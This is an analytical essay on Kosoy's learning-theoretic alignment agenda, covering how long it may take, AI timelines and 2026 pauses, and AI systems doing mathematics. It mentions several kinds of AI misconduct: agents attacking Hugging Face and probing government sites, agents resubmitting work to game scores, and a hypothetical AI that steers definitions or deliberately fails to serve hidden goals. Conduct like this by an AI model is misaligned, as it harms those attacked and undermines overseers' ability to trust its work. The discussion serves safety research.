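Guaranteed safe AI avoids some of the hardest questions in Kosoy's agenda. Designers can verify a policy without determining whether the system is an agent or what its goals are, so they don't need a measure of agency. The system also doesn't have to identify a single user and infer that person's goals, as a superimitator must. In principle, verification also deals with an AI that behaves well only while people can stop it, because the proof covers the policy's behavior in every situation in the world model, including those where nobody can intervene.

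The designers need almost nothing from the theory of agents for a firewall or a program translator. For a power grid or a fleet of warehouse carts, they would benefit from results about learning with imperfect models and exploring safely. Any such theorem could be useful as soon as somebody proved it. They could also reuse parts of a world model or a specification for the next AI system, whereas a company has to repeat its tests on every new model.

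An AI meant to defend humanity against other AI would need far more. It would have to act among people and other AI systems that respond to it, and nobody would directly observe many of the harms. Its designers would then face Kosoy's problems of value ontology and of guarantees for the one world people live in. Dalrymple hoped to avoid a full theory of human values by using the AI for a limited time and forbidding only the worst outcomes. It is still a conjecture that this can be done, and ARIA's current work on firewalls will not test it.

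## How long the theory needs and how long there is

Some uses of Kosoy's theory need only a few theorems, while a superimitator would need nearly all of it, so the chance that theorists finish in time is different for each use. That chance depends on how many years of work remain and how many years are left before AI becomes dangerous, and nobody knows either number well.

### Progress since 2018

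Theorists have partial results on all five of the agenda's key problems, but they have not solved any of them.

| Key problem | Partial result | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computational resource constraints | Fast predictors for highly repetitive sequences | A rich prior with which an agent can learn and plan quickly |
| Frequentist guarantees | Regret bounds for agents with partial hypotheses | Bounds that allow for traps, passwords and other agents |
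| Value ontology | Infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which goals can refer to computations | Guarantees about how well such an agent would pursue its goals |
| Cartesian privilege | The same framework, which gives the agent no special place in the universe | Practical learning algorithms |
| Descriptive agent theory | A formula for how much agency a policy has | A version that accounts for computing time and identifies goals reliably |

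Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* in April 2023 that most of the work was still to do. She also wrote that progress had been "pretty good" for the hours people had put in, and that they had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole programme. That December she said there was a long way to go in the second step of her conservative procedure, in which theorists develop the mathematics. She was more confident about the direction of the work than its speed. Her impression was that Yudkowsky thought a good theory of rational agents was far off, whereas she had a picture of what it would look like and a concrete path to it.

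Theorists have since made most of their progress on the first two problems. According to Kosoy's list of her online posts, infra-Bayesian physicalism appeared in November 2021 as a long essay with two more instalments of proofs. Her bandit paper followed in May 2024, and two more papers in April and June 2025. The three papers on sequence prediction from 2026 bring the total to six papers in less than three years, about two a year.

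This count is a poor guide to the time remaining, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. The frugal universal prior might take longer than all the work so far, or one good idea might be enough. Some solutions also cover only part of a problem. For example, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein enabled agents to predict one another without an endless chain of simulations by giving them a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what such agents will do. But there are many possible reflective oracles, and every agent has to use the same one, so somebody would have to coordinate the designs in advance. An AI that defends people against other developers' AI can't rely on such coordination. Kosoy's funding request still lists interaction between agents as one of CORAL's three main areas of work.

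Few people can judge this research, so outside review is valuable. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, one of the main meetings in the field, includes an eight-minute talk by Kosoy on *Ambiguous Online Learning*. This is good evidence that other specialists take the mathematics seriously, though they were not judging whether it will help align AI.

### A team of two

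According to the request, CORAL had two people and had spent about $400,000 in the past year, with money from ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. Kosoy asked on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, for about a year's salary and expenses for a third researcher. The request raised nothing. CORAL may have found the money elsewhere, but at that point it was struggling to pay for one more person.

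Suitable people are scarce too. When asked how the project might fail, Kosoy first said that CORAL might not find the right researcher, and then that it might hire someone without the skill. Between March 2022 and February 2025, she had already advertised a job explaining infra-Bayesianism and another for a mathematician, announced a prize, offered places in a training programme and asked who would be interested in being mentored. The wider field is also small. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency in March 2026, with room for about 35 people.

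More researchers would help only if they could divide the work. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme does little to speed it up. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disputes this for its own programme, which it says has many problems that people could start on at once. Kosoy hoped that recruitment would speed up progress by a significant factor. The table above partly supports her, since one person could study traps while another improved the measure of agency. But a proof about superimitation would draw on several of these results, so it would have to wait for them.

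### What it would mean to finish

In her 2025 exchange with the critic who doubted that explicitly Bayesian methods could soon rival large language models, Kosoy wrote of completing the theory of agents. The critic was unsure that anyone could complete it and particularly sceptical that it could happen soon, but agreed that alignment seems to need a more rigorous theory of agency.

Kosoy replied that she meant "complete" in the sense that information theory is complete, since it exists and engineers can use it to design communication systems. She also mentioned computational complexity theory, where the most famous conjectures remain unproved but researchers know what complexity is and can work it out for many problems of interest. She conceded that "create" would have been a better word, and the critic accepted this.

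This makes the goal easier to reach, since the theory does not have to answer every question about agents, but it also makes it harder to predict when the theory will be ready. Engineers could use parts of information theory long before they had codes that came close to its limits. A theory of agents might also become useful in stages, with no particular theorem marking its completion.

### How fast AI systems are improving

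Developers can build capable AI without the theory. Kosoy told Petillo that enough brute-force search for whatever succeeds in a complicated environment will eventually produce intelligent agents, as evolution produced the human brain. She said alignment is different, using Soares's image of a "basin of attraction". Many starting points lead to capability, but no similar process pulls an agent towards human values. If this is right, capabilities will keep improving while the theory is unfinished.

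METR measures one aspect of this improvement with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

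The speed of the trend depends on which models one includes. In METR's January table, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The table below shows how long after March 2026 the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) if it was 16 hours in that month and kept doubling at a constant rate.

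| Doubling time | Time to reach one working month | Time to reach one working year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

Even the slowest of these trends reaches a working year before 2030, but there are good reasons not to read the table as a forecast of danger. The starting point is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

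The longer horizons may not have a clear meaning. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa points out that the harder tasks in METR's set are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve working with other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the whole project alone. Kwa thinks there is no right answer as to which, because METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction.

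Growth could also speed up. An AI that could do every task a person can do would have an infinite horizon, which no steady series of doublings reaches. According to Kwa, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model is highly sensitive to how growth accelerates, and there is little data on this. To illustrate with numbers that aren't the project's, if the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months (4 / 0.1). If each takes only 5% less time, this happens after 80 months, and with no acceleration it never happens. A few noisy measurements can't easily distinguish between these cases.

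### One deadline has already passed

AI systems are already dangerous in the weaker sense, that they can cause real harm outside tests. OpenAI's agents did so when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's own ratings of cyber capability also support this. In February 2026, the company treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" for the first time, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra became its first model at the next level, "Critical", according to its *Path to Astra*.

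No theory of agents was ready for either event. But neither the attack nor the rating shows that AI is dangerous in the stronger sense of being able to defeat human defences altogether. The Critical rating is a company's judgement about one kind of ability, and OpenAI limits who can use the full version of the rated system. People also stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The theory can still be ready before the stronger kind of danger arrives, though the time left can only be forecast.

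### Fast and slow forecasts

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes explosive within a few years. Kosoy's critic noted that, on this view, researchers would have had about two years to develop a safer technology that companies could adopt. Kosoy did not claim the theory could meet such a deadline, and she thought any method was unlikely to reduce the risk noticeably in two years.

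Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which questioned a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, half of the 80%.

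These dates are probably too late to use as a deadline for the theory. The institute's definition requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but an AI could be worse than a good lawyer or editor and still defeat human defences. The institute also found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The time-horizon trend, however, could make the danger look closer than it is, because an AI that completes long programming tasks may still lack abilities it would need to overpower people.

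### Kosoy's own estimate

Kosoy's programme makes most sense if there is a lot of time. In late 2023 she told Petillo that AI that could threaten human survival was probably multiple decades away, and called forecasts of AGI within ten years "a little extreme". In the 2025 exchange, she thought it more likely than not that people had over 15 years, which would put the danger after 2040. This is a weaker claim than "multiple decades", but compatible with it because it sets only a minimum.

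Her 2026 conditions for building a superintelligence do not mention a date.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 weakens part of her original argument for theory, because it closely resembles the signs she had expected to appear only when it was almost too late. If she was right about those signs, there is much less time than she thought. If there are still decades, such incidents give far more warning than she expected, which strengthens the case for learning from failures by experiment.

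### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how the two uncertain numbers combine. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose danger, in the stronger sense, has the same chance h of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. The chance of getting through N years safely is then (1 − h)^N. If the median time to danger is M years, then (1 − h)^M = 1/2, and so

P(theory is in time) = 2^(−N/M)

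where N is the number of years the theory needs. A median of 4 years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 16%, and a median of 20 years to about 3.4%.

| Years the theory needs | M = 4 | M = 10 | M = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 59% | 81% | 90% |
| 8 | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| 15 | 7% | 35% | 59% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 13% | 35% |

The M = 4 column represents a fast view, with an even chance of danger by late 2030. M = 20 is close to the superforecasters' date. If Kosoy was right in 2025 that the median was more than 15 years away, a theory that needed 15 years from that year had at least an even chance of being ready in time.

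The chance of finishing in time depends only on the ratio of N to M, so a partial result that needs 3 years has the same 59% chance on the fast view as a 15-year theory has on the slow one. That is a strong reason for people who expect rapid progress to work on partial results that are useful alone, such as a bound for safe exploration. But the 59% is only the chance of finishing such a result, which may do little to protect anyone from a superintelligence.

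Suppose someone deciding whether to join the agenda would shorten a 15-year project by one year. In the model, this raises the chance of success by 1.4 percentage points when M is 4, and by 2.1 points when M is 20. The fast view therefore makes a saved year only about a third less valuable, even though it makes success eight times less likely. Short timelines are a better reason to doubt that the full theory will be ready than to avoid working on it.

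### What the model leaves out

The yearly chance of danger is probably not constant, since AI is improving. If it rises over time and the median stays at 4 years, short projects are more likely to be ready in time and long ones less likely. For example, if danger can't arrive in the next two years and the yearly chance is constant after that, the 3-year result's chance rises from 59% to 71%, while the 15-year theory's falls from 7% to about 1%.

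The model also treats N as known. If the theory is equally likely to need 5 years or 25, the average is still 15, but with M = 4 the chance rises to about 22%, almost all of it from the 5-year case. Uncertainty about how hard the problems are therefore helps the theorists, because a lucky breakthrough raises their chance more than an equally large delay lowers it.

Someone unsure about M should average the chances, not the medians. If a theory takes 15 years, giving equal weight to M = 4 and M = 20 yields about a 33% chance that it is ready in time, while using their average, M = 12, yields 42%.

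The table is too optimistic. It assumes that the theory is possible, which the critic doubted. It also allows no time after the theory is finished for engineers to build a system and developers to start using it. If those steps took another 5 years, the 7% would become 3%. N and M are also not independent. A theorem that makes learning more efficient could bring the danger forward, while more capable AI could help theorists finish sooner.

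### What a slowdown or a larger team would add

If AI development stopped for two years while theorists continued, the 15-year theory would be exposed to only 13 years of risk, and with M = 4 its chance of being ready in time would rise from 7% to about 11%. The same pause would raise the 3-year result's chance from 59% to 84%. A short pause therefore helps mainly with work that is nearly finished. The pause would have to last 11 years to give the full theory an even chance on the fast view.

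This calculation assumes that the danger stops growing during the pause. If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms, they might quickly catch up when the pause ended, and the theorists would have gained less than two years. A pause that also stopped theoretical research would gain them no time.

A larger team could have a greater effect. Suppose that, with the present staff, the theory needs 15 years of work, of which 5 must be done in sequence and 10 can be divided among researchers. Five times as many equally productive researchers would finish in 5 + 10/5 = 7 years. On the fast view, this raises the chance from 7% to 30%, far more than a two-year pause does. At CORAL's reported spending, the larger team would cost about $2 million a year. Equally productive researchers would be hard to add, though, since Kosoy has had trouble finding even one more suitable person and would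 have to train anyone she hired. In her request, she allowed about a year to hire and train one person and produce papers with them.

### What people would do with the time

MIRI turned to policy because its people thought too little time remained for theory. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy asked what a successful policy would be "buying us time for", and her own answer is theory.

Another answer, Yudkowsky's, is to make humans more intelligent first, but Kosoy thinks that greatly enhancing adult intelligence would be harder than aligning AI. She thinks enhancement that starts before birth is more feasible but would take too long. She also worries that altering the brain, which is poorly understood, could change a person's values in ways that are hard to detect, and that the necessary experiments would be illegal in most countries. These objections are serious, but the one about time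 also applies to her own programme if the theory needs several decades.

People could also postpone advanced AI indefinitely. Kosoy objects that they would then need to stop anyone from ever building it, without advanced AI to help them, and that this is probably much harder than solving alignment. They would also give up the benefits of aligned AI.

Some people who favour a long pause have not settled on one use for it. One commenter expects the problem to become acute within 25 years. The commenter's best guess is that if people avoid disaster until then, it will be because they slowed AI down, not because they solved alignment. But the commenter is fairly optimistic that researchers would work something out if the pause lasted for decades. This view is compatible with Kosoy's position, but it gives no reason to prefer her programme to other research.

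### The calls and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence forever, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready. If the delay worked completely and the danger then resumed at the fast view's yearly rate, a theory begun now that takes 15 years would have roughly a 70% chance of being ready in time. This is one of the 2026 proposals that would matter for the full theory, because the delay would cover most of the time the theory might need.

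Company leaders called for less definite measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators might find problems earlier, but their presence alone does not give theorists more time.

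The actual pauses have been short or have no stated end. OpenAI's August pause in one kind of training lasted two weeks. Even if all AI progress had stopped then, the 7% in the model would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In September the company announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), OpenAI will resume once it is confident it has additional safeguards. OpenAI could meet that condition, which concerns its own controls, years before anyone has a theory of agents.

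A longer pause would need governments, and the American one has shown little interest. In the same month as Amodei's proposal, the Associated Press published *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). There is some precedent for restraint. In an online discussion about safer AI technology, a sceptic asked whether humanity had ever deliberately replaced a technology with a safer but less competitive one. Others mentioned safety regulation in general, and said people had largely held back from human cloning and biological weapons. The sceptic thought solar power was the best example but doubted how much of its success came from policy. These cases show that governments can restrict useful technologies, though a ban on cloning, unlike a pause in AI, does not have to hold while each country fears that another will win a race.

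CORAL has promised to support a global moratorium. If theorists could keep working during it, as in Kosoy's conservative procedure, they would gain as much time as the moratorium lasted. CORAL gives up little by making this promise now, because it is not building a superimitator, but the promise would matter if the theory came close to producing one.

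## Letting AI systems do the theoretical work

Kosoy has had trouble finding even one more theorist, but AI systems could serve as the extra researchers. OpenAI published a large collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company estimates that an average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. If such models could do most of the remaining work on a theory of agents, theorists might finish it in a few years instead of 15.

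### What AI systems can do in mathematics

Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes FrontierMath as a benchmark of expert-level problems. The people who wrote the problems already know the answers, so a program can mark an AI system's work. In September 2026, Epoch found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI expanded its tests on research problems after its existing benchmarks saturated, meaning scores were too high to tell strong systems apart.

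Open research problems are much harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose problems he considered significant and difficult. Each AI system had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a time limit of 72 hours.

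To succeed, a system had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each one follows from the rules of logic.

Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Extra attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought Astra's total to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra solved two of the five every time it tried, and each of the other three in a third or half of its attempts.

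These scores may understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the written proof was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. The proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

Companies have reported more impressive results from their own experiments. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions advances from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, but OpenAI has published the most:

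| Announced in 2026 | Claim | What outsiders could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Ten results on problems open for at least a decade | Lean proofs of all ten |
| 8 September | A solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow | A written proof and a Lean proof, which differ in places |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results | All the manuscripts, with Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results |
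| 26 October | A proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The model's output |
| 26 October | A proof that Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, exists mathematically | Nothing yet; five physicists are examining 1,147 pages |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the August proofs contain no unproven steps. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments and put them into Lean, and people helped write them up.

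The October collection is much more uneven. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the 372 families correspond to about 9% of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error ruined one manuscript and two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the faults were in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

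If each family has one main result, about 216 of the 372 have no formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the work to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious. The most famous claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims and that such checks usually take months or years.

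### Which steps of the work this covers

Proving theorems is only one part of theoretical work on alignment:

| Step | Example from Kosoy's agenda | What AI systems showed in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a question | How should an agent explore when some mistakes are permanent? | People chose many of the problems, though a model may have posed some |
| Find definitions | What makes a program an agent, and how much of one is it? | Little |
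| State a conjecture | Two physicalist agents with similar evidence will reach similar beliefs | Mostly tests of conjectures that people had already stated |
| Prove or refute it | An agent's regret grows no faster than √T | A great deal |
| Judge the assumptions | Do real users behave as the theorem requires? | Nothing |

For the Erdős test, people did the first three steps decades ago. It is less clear whether people did them for the October collection. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specialised or went against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer when a magazine asked, according to Infobae.

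The Navier–Stokes result also began with human ideas. The equations date from the nineteenth century, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question a prize problem in 2000. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the AI used, called forcing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents.

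Few problems in Kosoy's agenda are stated precisely enough to hand to an AI system. Someone who proposed a frugal universal prior could ask an AI system to prove that agents can plan quickly with it. But the prior also has to be rich enough for the real world, and someone has to define that requirement mathematically before anyone can ask for a proof that the prior meets it.

AI systems could help soonest by refuting false conjectures. A system that refuted one of Erdős's conjectures in all six attempts would probably have quickly refuted Kosoy's conjecture that an ideal agent's policy determines its goal. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mentioned a conjecture that certain axioms single out the worst-case rule of infra-Bayesianism. She thought a proof would resolve much of the doubt about the rule. Proving this conjecture is a good problem to give to an AI once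 somebody has written down the axioms.

Kosoy is willing to accept theorems that rest on well-supported but unproved conjectures, and better refutations would affect these theorems too. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, had that kind of support, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that researchers had long assumed it was true. If OpenAI's disproof of it is correct, human experts' failure to refute a conjecture is weaker evidence than it seemed. A conjecture about agents would deserve more trust if AI systems had also tried hard to refute it and failed.

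By December 2026, no AI system was widely known to have settled one of the agenda's open problems. Press accounts of the October collection list number theory, geometry, mathematical physics and other fields, but not the theory of agents. In alignment research, Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues built automated researchers that ran experiments, while ARIA was still developing tools to help AI agents write proofs about engineered systems. Theorists may be using AI with less publicity. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

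### What Lean checks

Lean can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is about the right thing. The warehouse cart can illustrate the difference.

Suppose one of the two corridors is always clear and the other always blocked. The cart goes left on its first trip, and if the left corridor is blocked it goes right on every later trip. Then one can prove:

If the cart can always return to the start, then Regret(T) ≤ 1 for every T.

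The proof takes two lines. If the left corridor is clear, the cart earns a point on every trip. If the right one is clear, it earns a point on every trip except the first. Lean would accept this proof once someone had written it out formally.

Now suppose the left corridor ends in a stairwell. The cart falls in on its first trip, and after 1,000 trips its regret is 1,000. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this warehouse, because it limits regret to at most 1 only for carts that can always return.

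The condition is easy to see in that version. But the author could instead define an "environment" as a place where the cart can always return, and then prove that regret is at most 1 in every environment. The condition would then appear only in the definition, possibly thousands of lines before the theorem. A reader who took "environment" in its ordinary sense would wrongly think the theorem covered stairwells.

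A theorem can also be vacuous. If its conditions contradict each other, no cart satisfies them, and any conclusion follows, including zero regret. Lean accepts such proofs too. TauCetiProject, which develops a library of mathematics in Lean, therefore instructs its AI reviewers to look for vacuous statements and for formal statements that do not match the intended ones.

This is a practical difficulty for alignment because most theorems about learning agents assume there are no traps. In the 2025 exchange about competing with language models, Kosoy's critic doubted that results for environments "without traps" would be relevant to building a safe language-model agent. Using an AI system to prove many more such results would not answer that criticism.

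The written explanation can be wrong too, even when the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

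They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the two versions prove different bounds by different methods. OpenAI explains the differences by saying its models may have found two distinct proofs. According to Hindustan Times, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

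People would use a theory of agents to judge designs that no theorem covers exactly. To do this, they need the written argument, because it explains which features of a design make it safe. If the argument is wrong, they may misjudge the next system even though the original theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. Their argument applies to methods that must work for every possible text, so specialists can still read a few pages of definitions and decide whether they mean what they should.

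### Unfinished agendas as instructions

Vladimir Nesov thinks that if AI systems become good enough to take over research, unfinished agendas will be more valuable than they seem. In a 2025 comment on *abramdemski's Shortform* (2020), a long-running thread of short posts by Abram Demski, he wrote that people could prompt a capable AI to pursue even a hopelessly incomplete agenda. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which research is worth doing.

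Theorists should therefore sometimes work on questions that humans alone could not answer for decades. They would aim to clarify the questions within a few years so that AI systems could take over. On this view, Kosoy's list of five problems is useful now, even though none of them has been solved.

Demski replied that this makes less sense for research meant to change what happens during the critical period. He wanted a safer kind of AI to be almost ready, with support from part of the safety community, so that companies could switch to it when they saw signs of trouble. A set of ideas that an AI might develop later would not give them that option.

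Nesov answered that AI help could change how close an idea is to being ready. Even a well-developed theory would lack the software to replace the enormous networks that companies train, so anyone who expected to have only two years would need AI help anyway. He included in the critical period the time when people still control AI systems, or when roughly aligned systems are trying to help. He thought that during this time the existing research culture would influence what the systems developed.

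Demski's reply is persuasive for a company that has to decide what to deploy next month. Nesov's argument is better suited to foundational work, where a clear definition may keep an AI system from working on the wrong problem. That argument depends on the agenda being good, since a badly chosen question would misdirect thousands of AI systems.

One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* similarly wrote that it was fashionable to talk about automating alignment research, but asked, "who is thinking hard about what those armies of researchers are supposed to do?" Solving Kosoy's problems could be one of their main tasks.

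A commenter there partly disagreed. The commenter thought future AI capabilities would suit Kosoy's agenda surprisingly well, but that work on superintelligence safety in the AIXI setting was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research. The commenter didn't name those agendas or explain why they were better, and other readers asked for an explanation.

The commenter has a reasonable case. Experimental agendas can use automated researchers now, and their results concern the kind of networks that companies build. Kosoy's problems are easier to grade in one respect, because once somebody has stated a theorem formally, Lean can check whether each attempted proof is correct. A public test of a model's honesty is a much rougher measure of what people care about. But many of Kosoy's problems have not yet been stated formally, so experimental agendas probably have more use for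 automated researchers for the next year or two.

### Relying on a system nobody trusts yet

This plan is somewhat circular, because people want the theory to tell them whether a powerful AI system is trustworthy, but a powerful AI system would have helped to write it. If that system had goals of its own, it might steer the theory towards conclusions that served them.

The usual reply is that nobody has to trust a proof's author, because proofs are much easier to check than to find. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. For the Erdős problems, Epoch AI used a checker that Lean's developers designed to withstand attempts to cheat. Epoch assumes that Lean itself has bugs but expects false results to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise.

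This reply is good but incomplete. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. That wouldn't work with Lean, which would reject an invalid proof every time.

But it works only for formal proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that research-level written arguments are hard to verify without expert review. Experts can't always follow what AI systems write. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

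The amount of material makes this worse. One specialist spending a week on each of the 372 families in OpenAI's collection would need about seven years. CORAL's two people could ask other AI systems to review the work, but then they would have to trust the reviewers. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the collection, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Without an expert check, nobody can tell whether the result or the review is wrong.

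The choice of definitions is a greater weakness, because an AI system could influence it without giving a false proof. Suppose theorists ask a system to formalise "harm", and it offers three definitions. It reports that it could not prove any useful guarantee for the two strict ones, but it proves an elegant theorem for the third, which leaves out harm done by persuading people. Lean would accept the proof, and theorists may well adopt the third definition because they need theorems to build on.

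The system might also have deliberately failed with the strict definitions. This would be hard to detect, since even an honest system fails at most difficult problems, as Astra did with 63 of the 68 Erdős problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model did not solve, because he thinks open science requires it. Such a list would also help alignment theory, since a system that kept failing on one kind of question might be avoiding it.

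Theorists can reduce the risk by first settling the definitions and the statement to be proved, then letting the AI answer only with a formal proof or disproof, much as Epoch AI did with Erdős's problems. They could also ask systems from several companies to look for a design that meets a definition of safety but still does something terrible. People can often judge such an example for themselves, even if they could not have thought of it.

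These precautions limit the untrusted system mostly to the step people can check. They also leave a small number of human theorists to choose the questions and definitions, and much of the agenda's remaining difficulty is in making those choices.

### Faster theory and faster AI

If AI systems shortened the work from 15 years to 5, and the median time until danger were 4 years, the theory would have a 42% chance (2^(−5/4)) of being ready in time, compared with 7% without their help.

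To cut the work from 15 years to five, AI systems would have to do more than prove theorems. If finding proofs takes six of the 15 years, for example, nine would remain even if AI systems found every proof instantly. They would also have to speed up the choice of questions and definitions, where there is much less evidence that they can help and much more reason to worry about their influence.

The same systems can also speed up research that makes AI more powerful. A model that can find new algorithms for theorists can also look for more efficient ways to train networks, which will usually be more profitable for its owner. If AI help cut both periods in the timing model to a third, the theory would take five years, the median time to danger would fall from 4 years to 16 months, and the chance of the theory being ready in time would be 7% again.

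It is hard to say whether alignment theory or capability research would gain more from AI assistance. Theorists don't need new data centres, and Lean can check formal proofs with little computation. But capability researchers can measure their progress without first defining human values, and there are far more of them.

AI companies may also get the best systems first. OpenAI described the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the model was for internal use. The October manuscripts also came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI gave no release date for the model when it published them. Until outside theorists have access to such models, the companies that own them decide how much to use them for alignment theory.
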